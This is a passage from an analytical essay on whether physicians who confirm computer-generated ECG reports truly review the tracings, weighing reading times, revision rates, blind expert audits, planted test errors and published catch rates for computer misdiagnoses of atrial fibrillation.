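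A reading time of six seconds does not show whether a physician looked at the ECG tracing or only read the computer's report. People searching a picture move their eyes about three times a second, so six seconds allows about eighteen to twenty glances. That is enough to visit each of the twelve leads once and still read a line or two of text, or to read the whole report twice without looking at a lead. An eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking, could distinguish these cases by showing how many glances fell on the waves and how many on the words.

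How much a glance can catch also depends on the error. If the program prints "sinus rhythm" over an obviously irregular heartbeat with no P waves, a cardiologist may notice the mistake in a second or two. A large rise in the ST segment across several leads is also hard to miss. But a glance won't reveal a slightly long QT interval, for the reason already given, or a small change from last year's tracing, which the physician has to open to make the comparison. Pacemaker pulses can also be faint on the screen.

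A six-second reading by an expert may therefore be a real review for some kinds of error and only a signature for others. The cardiologists interviewed by the Urban Institute described something close to this, since they corrected the errors they saw and seldom took measurements. Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the computer's errors are conspicuous, which reading times can't show.

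### Response times in São Paulo

Many hospitals can report how quickly they return an ECG, but few can report how long anyone looked at it. A large Brazilian study shows how easily the two are confused. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis in acute chest pain* (Accorsi, Pitta and colleagues, 2025) examined a telemedicine center at Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. Between August 2023 and March 2024, six emergency facilities in the city of Goiânia, which had no cardiologists on site, sent the center ECGs from adults with suspected heart attacks. Seventeen cardiologists worked in rotation, with one reporting on each ECG, and the center required a report within ten minutes.

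A neural network marked the waves, measured the intervals and flagged abnormalities before the cardiologist wrote the report. It gave priority to tracings with ST segment changes that suggested a heart attack. Over 22,159 tracings, the median response time was 75 seconds, and the middle half of reports took between 50 and 125 seconds. For the 202 tracings on which the cardiologists diagnosed a STEMI (a heart attack with a raised ST segment that usually needs urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery), the median was 375 seconds, and the middle half took between 207 and 655 seconds.

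Accorsi and colleagues variously call these figures response times, turnaround times and review times. Only the first two terms fit, because timing seems to have started when the tracing arrived. The reading itself may have taken much less time.

Cardiologists finished a quarter of the reports within 50 seconds and three quarters within 125. These times include the wait, so they are upper limits on the reading time. The patients had chest pain, their treating physicians had no cardiologist nearby, and the cardiologists wrote the reports themselves. If they could do this in about two minutes or less for most tracings, the five minutes in Medicare's fee schedule are too long even for careful work under pressure.

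The wait was probably short. The facilities sent 25,346 tracings over about eight months, or roughly one every 15 minutes, so a cardiologist would have been free for most of them unless the cardiologists had a lot of other work at the same time. The 75 seconds may therefore have been spent mostly on opening, reading and writing, which suggests a slower pace than the six seconds in the American study. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. An American cardiologist who confirms last week's tracing usually accepts a finished draft, and nobody is waiting for the reading to decide whether to transfer the patient.

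The median also leaves out some difficult tracings. The researchers excluded 3,187 as impossible to analyze, most because of poor recordings or misplaced leads and 633 because they showed atrial fibrillation. Cardiologists read atrial fibrillation every day, and its irregular rhythm may well take longer to assess than a normal one. Of the remaining tracings, 44% were normal.

Accorsi and colleagues credit the software for the speed, citing slower response times in earlier telemedicine studies, but they acknowledge that they had no comparison group without it. The difference in how the cardiologists treated the two kinds of tracing is more relevant to whether physicians review the computer's output than the software's effect on the total time.

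The four studies used four different clocks, which the next table sets side by side.

| Study | Readers | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman and colleagues | Physicians at three volunteer sites | One interpretation in daily practice, with an observer present | Median of 6 seconds |
| Brailer and colleagues | 22 cardiologists in an experiment | Reading of similar ECGs with and without computer text | 28% less time with the text |
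| Kashou and colleagues | 892 trainees, nurses and other professionals | Interpretation of the same ECGs, first without and then with computer text | 52 seconds less with the text |
| Accorsi and colleagues | 17 cardiologists at a telemedicine center | Response to an urgent request, including any wait | Median of 75 seconds, or 375 for heart attacks |

### Whether difficult tracings take longer

In São Paulo, heart-attack reports took five times as long as reports overall. The software had moved suspicious tracings to the front of the queue, so a longer wait probably doesn't explain the difference. At least a quarter of the heart-attack reports exceeded the center's ten-minute limit. Accorsi and colleagues attribute the delay to caution. The cardiologists had only the tracing and a few clinical details, and they discussed what else might have caused the changes before calling on a scarce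 catheterization team.

Somebody who only signed would have no reason to slow down in this way. This suggests that whether a physician slows down for some tracings is a better test than the median reading time. Two physicians could each sign 100 reports with a median of six seconds. The first might spend six seconds on every report and finish in ten minutes. The second might spend six seconds on each of 80 ordinary tracings and 90 seconds on each of 20 difficult ones, and finish in 38 minutes. The first physician's times give no sign that any tracing received more attention than another, while the second physician must have noticed something different about 20 of them.

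The six-second median in the Urban Institute's study could have come from either physician. We could learn far more than we can from the median if we knew how long the slowest fifth of the 411 readings took and whether those were the difficult tracings. The average time would help a little, since the second physician's average is about 23 seconds, but a few interruptions could raise an average just as much.

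Even if physicians clearly spend longer on difficult ECGs, they could be responding to the computer's text and not to the tracing. "Inferior infarct, possibly acute" is longer and more alarming than "Normal ECG". A physician who read only the computer's statements would spend more time on the first than the second, so reading times would rise with difficulty wherever the computer had recognized it. In São Paulo, the software gave cardiologists a similar cue by displaying a warning above tracings with a possible heart attack. Their discussions of other possible causes show that they went well beyond the warning in those cases, but not how closely anyone looked at the tracings without one.

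Edits create a similar problem. A physician who rewrites a report spends time typing, so readings that end in a revision will take longer than others. A hospital that found this difference would only confirm that physicians revise some reports. To learn more from reading times, it would have to measure the time before the first edit, or compare only the reports that physicians left unchanged.

The most informative comparison would hold the computer's text constant. Some tracings that the computer labelled "Normal ECG" are subtly abnormal. If a physician spends longer on those than on the truly normal ones, the extra time must be due to the waves, since the text is the same for both. This would be evidence of real review even where the physician left the report unchanged.

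Brailer and colleagues found that the computer saved the cardiologists in their study the most time on tracings with many unambiguous diagnoses. With a draft on the screen, a tracing with a long list of findings may therefore be quick to read, which suggests that "difficult" should mean ambiguous here. If a physician spent no longer on ambiguous tracings than on plain ones, that would be the strongest timing evidence that over-reading is often only signing.

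A very short reading time is generally stronger evidence than a long one. If a tracing was on the screen for one second, nobody checked it properly. If it was there for five minutes, the physician may have studied it closely or been interrupted.

### Batch queues

Supporters of the signing view also point to how physicians work through their ECGs. Most confirming physicians read from a worklist rather than opening one patient's chart at a time. At Northern Light Health, a hospital group that uses Oracle Health software, the tool for this is called Batch Accelerator. According to the group's instructions for cardiologists, it "allows quick interpretation of a series of ECGs that are ready to be signed."

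The physician creates a personal worklist, switches on the accelerator in a control panel and presses Start. The software builds a batch from the worklist and loads the tracings one after another. Cardiologists in a clinic are supposed to review their patients' ECGs from within the chart, but they can use the batch for other ECGs. Northern Light Health offers the same tool to certified primary care physicians (*ECG Management Ambulatory PCP ECG Privileges*, 2025).

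A queue of this kind makes signing without review easier. The next tracing appears automatically, and the physician can sign it without thinking about who the patient is or why somebody ordered the test. The more reports are waiting, the stronger the temptation to keep going at the same pace. Signing takes one click, but a primary care physician at Northern Light Health who wants a cardiologist's opinion on a tracing has to telephone, because the ECG won't automatically appear on the cardiologist's worklist.

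But the queue also removes work unrelated to reading. A physician who has to search for each patient, open the chart and find the ECG may spend half a minute doing so. Loading the tracings automatically saves that time without reducing the time available to look at them. The viewer's tools, including a panel with the patient's medications and past procedures, remain available. Reading 60 ECGs in one sitting is therefore weak evidence by itself that a physician only signed them. Radiologists and proofreaders also work through one item after another, and we don't assume from this that they aren't reading.

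One step in the cardiologists' instructions could provide better evidence of how carefully they read. Before signing, the cardiologist sets an indicator of whether the ECG is normal, which determines the folder the result goes to in the ordering physician's message center. If the cardiologist selects "None", the result goes to the folder for normal results. A report that reads "Abnormal ECG" can therefore arrive among the normal ones, where a busy ordering physician may open it last. A hospital could count these mismatches for each cardiologist. A high count would suggest haste, although a cardiologist could also read every tracing carefully and neglect the indicator.

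Signature times can also show the most time a physician could have spent reading a tracing, if the queue loads each one only after the physician signs the one before. If a physician signs at 9:00:00, 9:00:06 and 9:00:12, the second and third tracings had at most six seconds each. A hospital could calculate these intervals for thousands of reports without an observer and check whether they vary from one tracing to the next or stay nearly the same. The method works only if the system records signature times to the second and the physician doesn't open tracings in advance.

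### Bulk signing

In a batch queue, each tracing comes up on the screen before the physician signs its report, whereas a physician who signs in bulk can sign without opening any tracings. Northern Light Health's instructions describe tracings loading one after another, with no step for signing a whole batch at once. A hospital's use of a batch queue is therefore not evidence that its physicians sign in bulk.

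Where a system does permit bulk signing, it would be more direct evidence of whether physicians review the reports than any median reading time. A six-second reading might be an expert's quick look, but if the tracing never appeared on the physician's screen, the physician didn't look at it in that system. Signature times alone can't establish that a tracing was never displayed. A physician who signed twelve reports in the same second may not have read them, or may have studied all twelve over the previous half hour and then signed them together.

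To separate these cases, a hospital needs a log of when each tracing was on screen, who had it open and which signature finalized the report. The log must cover every place the physician might have seen the ECG, including the patient's chart and workstations outside the archive. Paper is the hardest to account for, because where physicians review printouts, as at the HealthPartners clinics, a physician could read every tracing without the log showing that any had been opened.

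## The argument that only known errors can tell review from signing

A third view is that revisions and reading times are indirect signs of review, because a physician can change many reports without correcting the ones that are wrong, or look at a tracing for a full minute without noticing the problem. The purpose of over-reading is to stop wrong reports from becoming final, so on this view it is real review to the extent that it catches errors. To measure that, researchers need to take a set of reports that someone else has established to be wrong and count how many the physician corrected.

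Researchers who study how people supervise automated systems reason similarly. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the supervisor's task as detecting wrong outputs and analyze it with signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what can stop a supervisor from noticing a warning sign: a badly designed screen, too little time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training. Of these, reading times bear only on whether the supervisor had enough time.

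Signal detection theory describes an observer's performance with two rates, hits and false alarms. In over-reading, these correspond to the catch rate and the unneeded-edit rate, and neither is very informative alone. A physician who rewrote every report could have a very high catch rate, and one who edited at random would change wrong reports no more often than correct ones. A high catch rate is therefore good evidence of review only if the physician also leaves most correct reports alone.

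### Why the revision rate can't reveal the catch rate

The revision rate *r*, as noted earlier, combines the computer error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the unneeded-edit rate *u*:

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *u*

A hospital that compares the computer's text with the signed text learns only *r*. The table shows how much *r* can fail to show about two invented physicians, first with a program that gets 15% of reports wrong and then with one that gets 2% wrong.

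| Computer error rate | Physician | Catch rate | Unneeded-edit rate | Revision rate | Wrong reports signed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | A | 90% | 5% | 17.8% | 150 |
| 15% | B | 30% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 1,050 |
| 2% | A | 90% | 5% | 6.7% | 20 |
| 2% | B | 30% | 5% | 5.5% | 140 |

With the weaker program, physician A corrects 1,350 of the 1,500 wrong reports and rewords 425 correct ones. Physician B corrects only 450 and rewords about 1,326. Each makes about 1,775 edits, so they look equally diligent by that count, but B signs seven times as many wrong reports.

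With the better program, both physicians reword correct reports equally often, so the revision rate does point to the better reader, but only weakly. When unneeded edits are equal, the gap between two revision rates is the gap between the catch rates multiplied by *e*, so it shrinks as programs improve. A 60-point gap in catch rates produces a 9-point gap in revision rates when 15% of reports are wrong, but only 1.2 points when 2% are wrong. If each physician had signed 1,000 reports, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally careful readers about a quarter of the time. Physician B could also close the gap by rewording another 12 of every 1,000 correct reports.

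Real figures allow an equally wide range of catch rates. Chiu and colleagues found a revision rate of 31.3% at Cedars-Sinai, and specialists at the Mayo Clinic rejected 13.5% of the reports from the same family of software. If 13.5% had also been the error rate at Cedars-Sinai, physicians there could have caught every error and changed 21% of the correct reports, caught no errors and changed 36% of the correct reports, or done anything in between. Chiu and colleagues had no independent reading of the tracings, so their data can't narrow the range.

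Hospitals could learn a little more by asking physicians why they made each edit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends this for AI decisions about people in general. Its *Human review* tells organizations to log every override and the reviewer's reasons. A similar log for ECGs would separate corrections from rewording, at least as physicians saw them, but it would not include the errors they overlooked.

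### Whether experts can agree on what is an error

The main objection to this view is that nobody can count known errors unless experts agree on them, and they often disagree. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of studies published from 1966 to 2002, found substantial disagreement among cardiologists. The "gold standard" in those studies was typically the consensus of an expert panel.

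Even two very experienced readers can differ over one common diagnosis. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* (Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared two cardiologists' readings of 1,843 ECGs that older people had recorded at home with a handheld device. For each ECG, the cardiologists could diagnose atrial fibrillation, reject it or say that they couldn't exclude it. They gave the same answer for 86.1% of the ECGs. Most of the ECGs didn't show atrial fibrillation, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they judged patients instead of single ECGs, they agreed on 66.3% of 190 people. One diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 72 of them and the other in 50.

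These were unusually hard cases. The device recorded only one lead, and a program and a nurse had already filtered out most of the ECGs without signs of atrial fibrillation. Hibbitt and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier trial in which cardiologists disagreed about atrial fibrillation on 7 of 2,592 twelve-lead ECGs. But 93% of the ECGs in that trial were normal, which makes agreement easy.

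Readers still disagree with twelve leads when the question is broader. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (Toba, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), three pediatric cardiologists looked for any abnormality on a guideline's list. Their first readings matched on 222 of 310 ECGs (about 71%). They most often missed an abnormal ST segment or T wave, which at least one of them overlooked on 34 of the 88 disputed ECGs. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, physicians judged from the ECG alone whether a patient's heart was short of blood, and agreement between pairs of readers ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.81.

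Experts agree more on narrow questions with urgent consequences. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.84 on whether an ECG showed a STEMI, a heart attack with a raised ST segment. A catch rate for missed STEMIs would therefore be more reliable than one covering every abnormality in the ECG library.

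Mistakes in the reference reading distort a physician's measured catch rate most when the computer makes few errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 computer reports are wrong. An expert panel finds all 200, but it also wrongly rejects 2% of the correct reports, which adds 196 false errors to its list. A physician who corrects 90% of the real errors and edits 5% of the correct reports would seem to have caught 190 of 396, or 48%. If 1,500 reports had been wrong, the same panel would have put the physician's catch rate at 81%. With 200 wrong reports, a careless physician who corrected only 30% of the real errors, and edited correct reports at the same rate, would score 18%. The panel could still tell the two physicians apart, but both scores would understate their true catch rates.

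### Settling the reference reading

The usual remedy is to use several readers who work independently. *Competence of general practitioners in requesting and interpreting ECGs* found that cardiologists varied too, and concluded that research may need two or three independent experts who must reach consensus where they disagree. The disputed findings included incomplete right bundle branch block and left anterior fascicular block. An audit could leave out such minor conduction disorders, since they have few clinical consequences and their diagnosis depends heavily on each reader's criteria.

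The experts should also read the ECGs without seeing the computer's text. The three cardiologists in the study by Toba and colleagues could see the program's measurements and diagnoses throughout. If the panel accepts a wrong statement, it never enters the list of errors. The confirming physician is also likely to accept such an error, so the measured catch rate would be too high.

Evidence from outside the tracing, such as a catheterization that shows a blocked artery, can settle some disputes. Without such evidence, a hospital could count only errors that every expert agrees on. This would make the list more reliable, but experts tend to agree on conspicuous mistakes, which physicians would probably catch more often than the rest.

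Some errors also matter more than others. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* used a list of 56 abnormalities divided into urgent, significant and nonsignificant. In *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, an expert panel disagreed with some part of a general practitioner's reading in 43 of 265 cases, but it disagreed with both the reading and what the practitioner did next in only 15. A physician who catches most urgent errors and ignores most trivial ones may have a poor overall catch rate and still protect patients well, so a hospital should calculate the rate separately for each category.

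A test based on known errors also needs a rule for what counts as a catch. In the Polish comparison, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, 58% of the wrong reports left out a real finding and 57% included a false one, so at least 15% did both. A physician who deletes the false finding from such a report but overlooks the missing one has caught only one of the two errors.

### Blind second readings of a random sample

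The most direct test is to draw signed ECGs at random and have experts read the tracings without seeing the computer's or the physician's text. Comparing the three readings shows how often the computer errs, how often physicians catch its errors, and how often they make unneeded edits. Because the physicians have already signed, the audit can't affect how carefully they read unless they knew it was coming.

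Researchers have audited general practitioners' ECG readings in this way. In *Interpretations of and management actions following ECGs in programmatic cardiovascular care*, a cardiologist and an expert general practitioner each described 300 ECGs before seeing the original reading, and another expert settled their disagreements. The sample contained all 265 ECGs that the practitioners had called abnormal, but only 35 of the 587 they had called normal. Sampling so few normal ECGs saves work but makes any estimate of overlooked abnormalities very uncertain, because each one found among the 35 would suggest about 17 among the 587.

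Some services build second readings into ordinary work. In the NHS breast screening program, two specialists examine every woman's mammograms separately, and a third reader or a group usually decides if they disagree, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Readers get through about two women's mammograms a minute. Because every case has a second reading to compare, nobody has to infer from this speed whether the readers are careful. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) describes a lighter version in an outpatient radiology practice, where software randomly picked cases for review from those radiologists were already reporting.

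The trouble is the number of tracings. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula for how many cases a study needs to measure how well a test detects disease. The same formula works for a physician who detects errors. For an expected catch rate *c* and a margin *L* on either side, with 95% confidence, the number of known errors is

1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *L*²

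Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. A random sample contains mostly correct reports, so the number of tracings needed is 246 divided by the computer's error rate. Experts must reread about 1,640 tracings if 15% of reports are wrong, and about 12,300 if 2% are wrong. Two experts who each spent one minute on each of the 12,300 tracings would need 410 hours between them. A margin of 10 points would reduce the 12,300 to about 3,100.

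All of this work produces one catch rate. A hospital that wants a rate for each physician needs 246 errors per physician, but the median physician in the Cedars-Sinai sample contributed only 177 reports. With a 2% error rate, these would include three or four wrong ones. Pooling all the physicians' reports provides enough errors, but the average could then hide a physician who signs every report without reviewing it.

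Rereading only the unchanged reports takes less work. With the program that gets 15% wrong, about 1.8% of the reports that physician A leaves unchanged are wrong, against 12.8% of physician B's. Among 300 unchanged reports from each, experts would find about 5 errors for A and 38 for B, so a fairly small audit could show that B misses many errors. It couldn't show that A is a good reader, however, because a low share of wrong reports might be due to a good program.

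Another way to save work is to start with a computer statement that is often wrong. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care for whom the program had diagnosed one of these two rhythms. It found 89 false diagnoses, 36 of which the physicians had not corrected. Nearly one in ten of these statements was wrong, so checking them found about five times as many errors per ECG as a random search with a 2% error rate would. But with only 89 errors, the catch rate still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the method can't find patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer missed.

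Second readings take place after the original review, so they pose few ethical problems until the experts find an error. If they discover a missed heart attack, they have to report it as well as record it. The hospital must decide beforehand who will correct the chart and tell the patient's physician, and do the rereading soon enough for the correction to be useful.

### Comparing reading time with difficulty

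Once an audit has identified the wrong reports, the hospital can check its software logs to see how long each tracing was open. These times can show more than a median such as the Urban Institute's six seconds. Inattention is a likely explanation for an error missed after three seconds. If the physician had the tracing open for two minutes and still missed the error, the tracing was probably difficult or the physician lacked the skill to read it.

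This takes little work once the logs exist, and it requires no deception. But speed can vary over a session for reasons unrelated to the tracing. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reexamined six radiology experiments to look for changes in speed and accuracy as readers worked through 27 to 100 cases. A hospital would need to make the same check for ECGs. If the hard tracings came at the end of a batch, when the physician was hurrying, the times would wrongly suggest that the physician couldn't tell hard from easy. Staff may also object to software that times them, and physicians who know about it can leave a tracing open while they do something else.

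### Hiding the computer's text

A physician who signs a wrong report may have failed to look at the tracing, or may have looked and been unable to see the error. Hiding the computer's text for some tracings helps separate these explanations, because the physician then has to write a reading from the waves alone. If the physician finds the problem without the text but signs wrong reports on similar tracings when the text is shown, lack of skill is not the reason.

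Choi and colleagues showed that a hospital can do this during live care. Throughout 2024, an emergency department in Busan, South Korea, alternated between days when an AI program's ECG reading appeared immediately and days when it appeared only after the physician had recorded an interpretation. The study included 1,524 patients.

The direct comparison of physicians and program was much smaller, with 118 ECGs, 60 of which showed a STEMI according to an expert panel. The physicians alone recognized 41 of the 60, and the program 58. Among the 58 ECGs without a STEMI, the physicians raised 9 false alarms and the program 14. The paper describes the panel as two physicians in one place and five in another, which makes its reference reading harder to judge. Choi and colleagues also alternated the days in a fixed pattern instead of choosing them at random, and the patients on the two kinds of day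 differed in sex, other illnesses and urgency. They studied emergency physicians who were treating the patients, so the figures don't describe confirming physicians.

The 19 STEMIs that the physicians missed illustrate the ethical difficulty. Hiding a useful warning puts patients at risk, and hiding it permanently would be hard to defend. Showing the text as soon as the physician has recorded a reading reduces the risk to a short delay. That delay hardly matters for routine over-reading, where the ECG may already have waited for days. The greater drawback is the time the physician spends writing a report from scratch.

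### Planting errors and withdrawing them before release

A hospital that plants reports it already knows to be wrong can collect 246 errors without rereading thousands of correct ones. The best model comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, to the routine work of a Boston hospital over nine months. The team gave the patients fictitious names, supplied matching histories and kept the readings out of the official record. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on one of these cases were then told that it was planted. None of the 14 radiologists reported having recognized one before then.

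The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so they could see many of the cancers they overlooked at work. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rarity, since people who seldom find something become less likely to report it. The two settings differed in other ways too, and the 30% figure, based on only 50 cancers, has a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge over-reading by laboratory tests in which half the reports are wrong. For the same reason, a hospital should plant errors sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did when they raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%.

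An ECG laboratory could copy most of this. The laboratory would attach a wrong computer statement to an old tracing with a settled diagnosis and put it in a physician's worklist under an invented name. The software would have to intercept the signed report before it reached a chart. At a hospital such as Northern Light Health, where signing generates a fee, it would also have to block the bill.

In *Don't blink*, researchers gave physicians four radiology reports and hid an irrelevant passage in one of them, either lines from a television show or a normal eye examination. This tests whether physicians read the text, but they could spot television dialogue in an ECG report without looking at the tracing. An ECG test therefore needs a plausible false statement that a physician can detect only by checking the tracing, and the program's own past mistakes are the obvious source.

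Airports have long faced the same problem. Their scanners can insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which lets supervisors measure how screeners perform on the job. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how screeners can recognize a test from flaws in the image or from a weapon in a place no terrorist would choose. Physicians might likewise recognize a test ECG if the patient has no earlier records or medications.

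Planted cases could also change the reviewing they are meant to measure. Phelps, Callen and colleagues (2018), in *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, concluded from psychological research that fictional targets make people less likely to miss rare ones. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds* reports a study by Sarah Lewis and colleagues in which extra cancers may have made experienced breast radiologists perform worse. A hospital that planted errors would have to check whether they affected the review of its genuine reports.

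Physicians may not welcome the idea. Phelps and colleagues asked academic radiologists whether departments should use fictional patients to monitor performance, and 44% disagreed while 31% agreed. Only 153 of the 1,503 contacted replied, so the split may not be typical. Of those who replied, 89% cited time away from clinical work as a barrier, 84% cited the confusion when a radiologist tries to phone in an abnormal result for a patient who doesn't exist, and 72% cited fear of being sued.

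The telephone call is the most serious of these for patients, because it takes a physician away from real patients to deal with a fictional heart attack. Evans and colleagues avoided such calls by revealing that the case was planted as soon as a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. An ECG system could do the same when the physician corrects the planted statement, and could withdraw the report silently if the physician signs it unchanged.

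Deception is easier to justify when physicians have agreed to it in general. All 14 radiologists in Boston gave written consent to the study without knowing which cases were false. For human review of AI decisions, the ICO lists a related option called "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. Consent probably makes physicians somewhat more careful, at least at first, so a catch rate from volunteers is likely to overestimate how many errors physicians usually catch. Who sees the results matters too. Almost all the radiologists who answered Phelps and colleagues thought that the person tested should receive them, but only 57% would have shown them to a supervisor in radiology, and 6% to a supervisor outside radiology.

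## Do confirming physicians catch the computer's errors?

Errors that ECG programs make in ordinary care can serve the same purpose as planted ones if experts find them afterwards. Several research teams have reread computer-interpreted tracings and looked up what physicians did about the programs' errors. Most of this work concerns atrial fibrillation. Programs often report this rhythm falsely, and physicians often prescribe anticoagulants for it, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

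The catch rates in these studies range from 53% to 94%, partly because the teams studied different physicians. In most cases, the physician treating the patient was expected to correct the error, not the one who signed the final report.

### False atrial fibrillation in Michigan

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation and found the diagnosis wrong on 442 (19%). The misread ECGs came from 382 of the 1,085 patients, and the team searched their medical records to see what happened next.

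The ordering physician corrected the error in 76% of the 382 patients but failed to correct it in the other 92. As a result, 39 patients received treatment they didn't need, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the mistake became a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. That diagnosis is hard to remove because the paroxysmal form comes and goes, so a normal ECG a month later doesn't contradict it.

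Bogun and colleagues give these harms as shares of all 382 patients, so the 39 wrongly treated patients appear as 10%, which is the risk when a computer makes this mistake. Among the 92 patients whose ordering physician accepted the error, the risk was 42%.

Neither figure shows what the confirming physicians did. They might have corrected some of the 92 errors later, or accepted errors that the ordering physician had already recognized.

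### Why cardiologists did better as first readers

Two of the Michigan researchers, Daejoon Anh and Frank Bogun, studied that question with S. Krishnan in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (2006). Cardiologists who were the first physicians to read an ECG corrected 94% of the computer's errors, and other physicians corrected 71%. Cardiologists who over-read an ECG did worse than those who read it first.

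If both papers describe the same patients, cardiologists would have been the first readers for only about a fifth of them, because that proportion makes 94% and 71% average out to 76%. Physicians from other specialties would then have seen most of the errors first. A hospital most needs the over-reading cardiologist to notice the mistake in these cases.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups were cardiologists. McLaren's review *ECG Computer interpretation errors* attributes it to over-reading cardiologists who aren't involved in the patient's care being more likely to accept the computer's interpretation. But this mostly restates the finding. These cardiologists might lack information, read harder tracings or be less attentive.

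The physician who reads first usually knows why the patient needed an ECG, and can feel the pulse or repeat the recording. The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* includes a tracing on which the patient's left leg had moved. The program misclassified the resulting ripples as atrial flutter, a fast but regular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. A careful reader could have recognized the mistake from lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms and showed no ripples, but it would have been much easier for someone who had seen the leg move.

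The two groups of cardiologists may also have read different tracings. A cardiologist who reads first often knows the patient's earlier ECGs, while an over-reader may receive tracings from the whole hospital. In some systems, such as Niagara Health's, the over-reader also sees the first physician's text. If the first physician has already fixed the obvious errors, the remaining ones are harder to spot, and even an attentive over-reader would catch a smaller share of them.

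The third possibility is that cardiologists pay less attention in the queue, where the next tracing is waiting and the treatment decision may be days old. If so, they should miss conspicuous errors, such as "atrial fibrillation" printed over a tracing with a clear P wave before every beat, as well as subtle ones. If missing information were the problem, the uncorrected errors would mostly be on tracings that are ambiguous without the patient's history. A hospital could test this by giving the same tracings to cardiologists in both roles, which would also rule out differences in the tracings' difficulty.

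In nine of the Swedish study's cases, a primary care physician asked a cardiologist about an ECG that the computer had misread, and the diagnosis was corrected every time. The cardiologists were not the patients' own physicians, so reading an ECG for someone else's patient doesn't have to lead to errors. But they had a specific question to answer, unlike a physician working through a queue, and the treating physician may also have given them the patient's history. Nine corrections out of nine could also easily happen with a true catch rate of 80%.

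### Errors that remained after over-reading

*A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (Smith, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) later measured the over-read itself. The study used 24,123 consecutive ECGs recorded over six months. Veritas, a conventional program, had interpreted them, and physicians had over-read its text. The team then ran a newer program, Cardiologs, on the same ECGs. At least one of the two programs reported atrial fibrillation on 858 ECGs, and experts judged a random 500 of these.

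Veritas was right about atrial fibrillation on 80.2% of the 500 ECGs and wrong on about 99. The physicians' final reading was right on only 62% of those 99 (confidence interval 52% to 71%), so physicians corrected about 61 of the errors and signed about 38 reports that were still wrong.

The same results show that over-reading also introduced errors. Physicians' final readings were right on 90.0% of the 500 ECGs, so 50 were wrong. Only about 38 of these can be errors that Veritas made. On the other 12 or so, the program had been right and the physician replaced its reading with a wrong one. Those are only 3% of the roughly 401 ECGs that Veritas read correctly, but about a quarter of the mistakes in the signed reports.

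Over-reading still cut the number of errors from 99 to 50, which physicians could not have done by only signing. The whole study averaged about 930 ECGs a week. Veritas would have been wrong about atrial fibrillation in six or seven of them, and about three would still have been wrong after a physician signed. These estimates leave out any atrial fibrillation that both programs missed.

Smith and colleagues designed the study to test Cardiologs, not to find out why physicians missed errors, so it can't distinguish a physician who never looked from one who looked and agreed with Veritas. Still, of the studies of atrial fibrillation, it most directly addresses what happens to a wrong computer statement when a physician signs the report.

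### Treating physicians and repeat recordings

The lowest catch rate comes from the Swedish study, whose 31 primary care centers all used the same ECG system. The researchers could find the physician's own interpretation for only 77 of the computer's 89 false diagnoses. Physicians had corrected 41 of those 77 (53%) and left 36 uncorrected. The catch rate across all 89 would be 60% if physicians had also corrected the other 12, and 46% if they had corrected none of them.

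The 53% includes help from cardiologists, who gave an opinion in nine cases. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians working alone corrected 32 of 68, or 47%. Some of the tracings were difficult. About half of the false diagnoses were due to extra beats, which make a normal rhythm irregular. Symptoms also gave little guidance, since nearly half of the patients had come for a routine appointment and only 3% because of palpitations.

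The highest overall correction rate comes from *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). Two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs and found 1,057 on which the patient had atrial fibrillation or the computer had reported it. The computer had reported it falsely on 98 of these and missed it on 119. Only 17 of these 217 errors (7.8%) went uncorrected.

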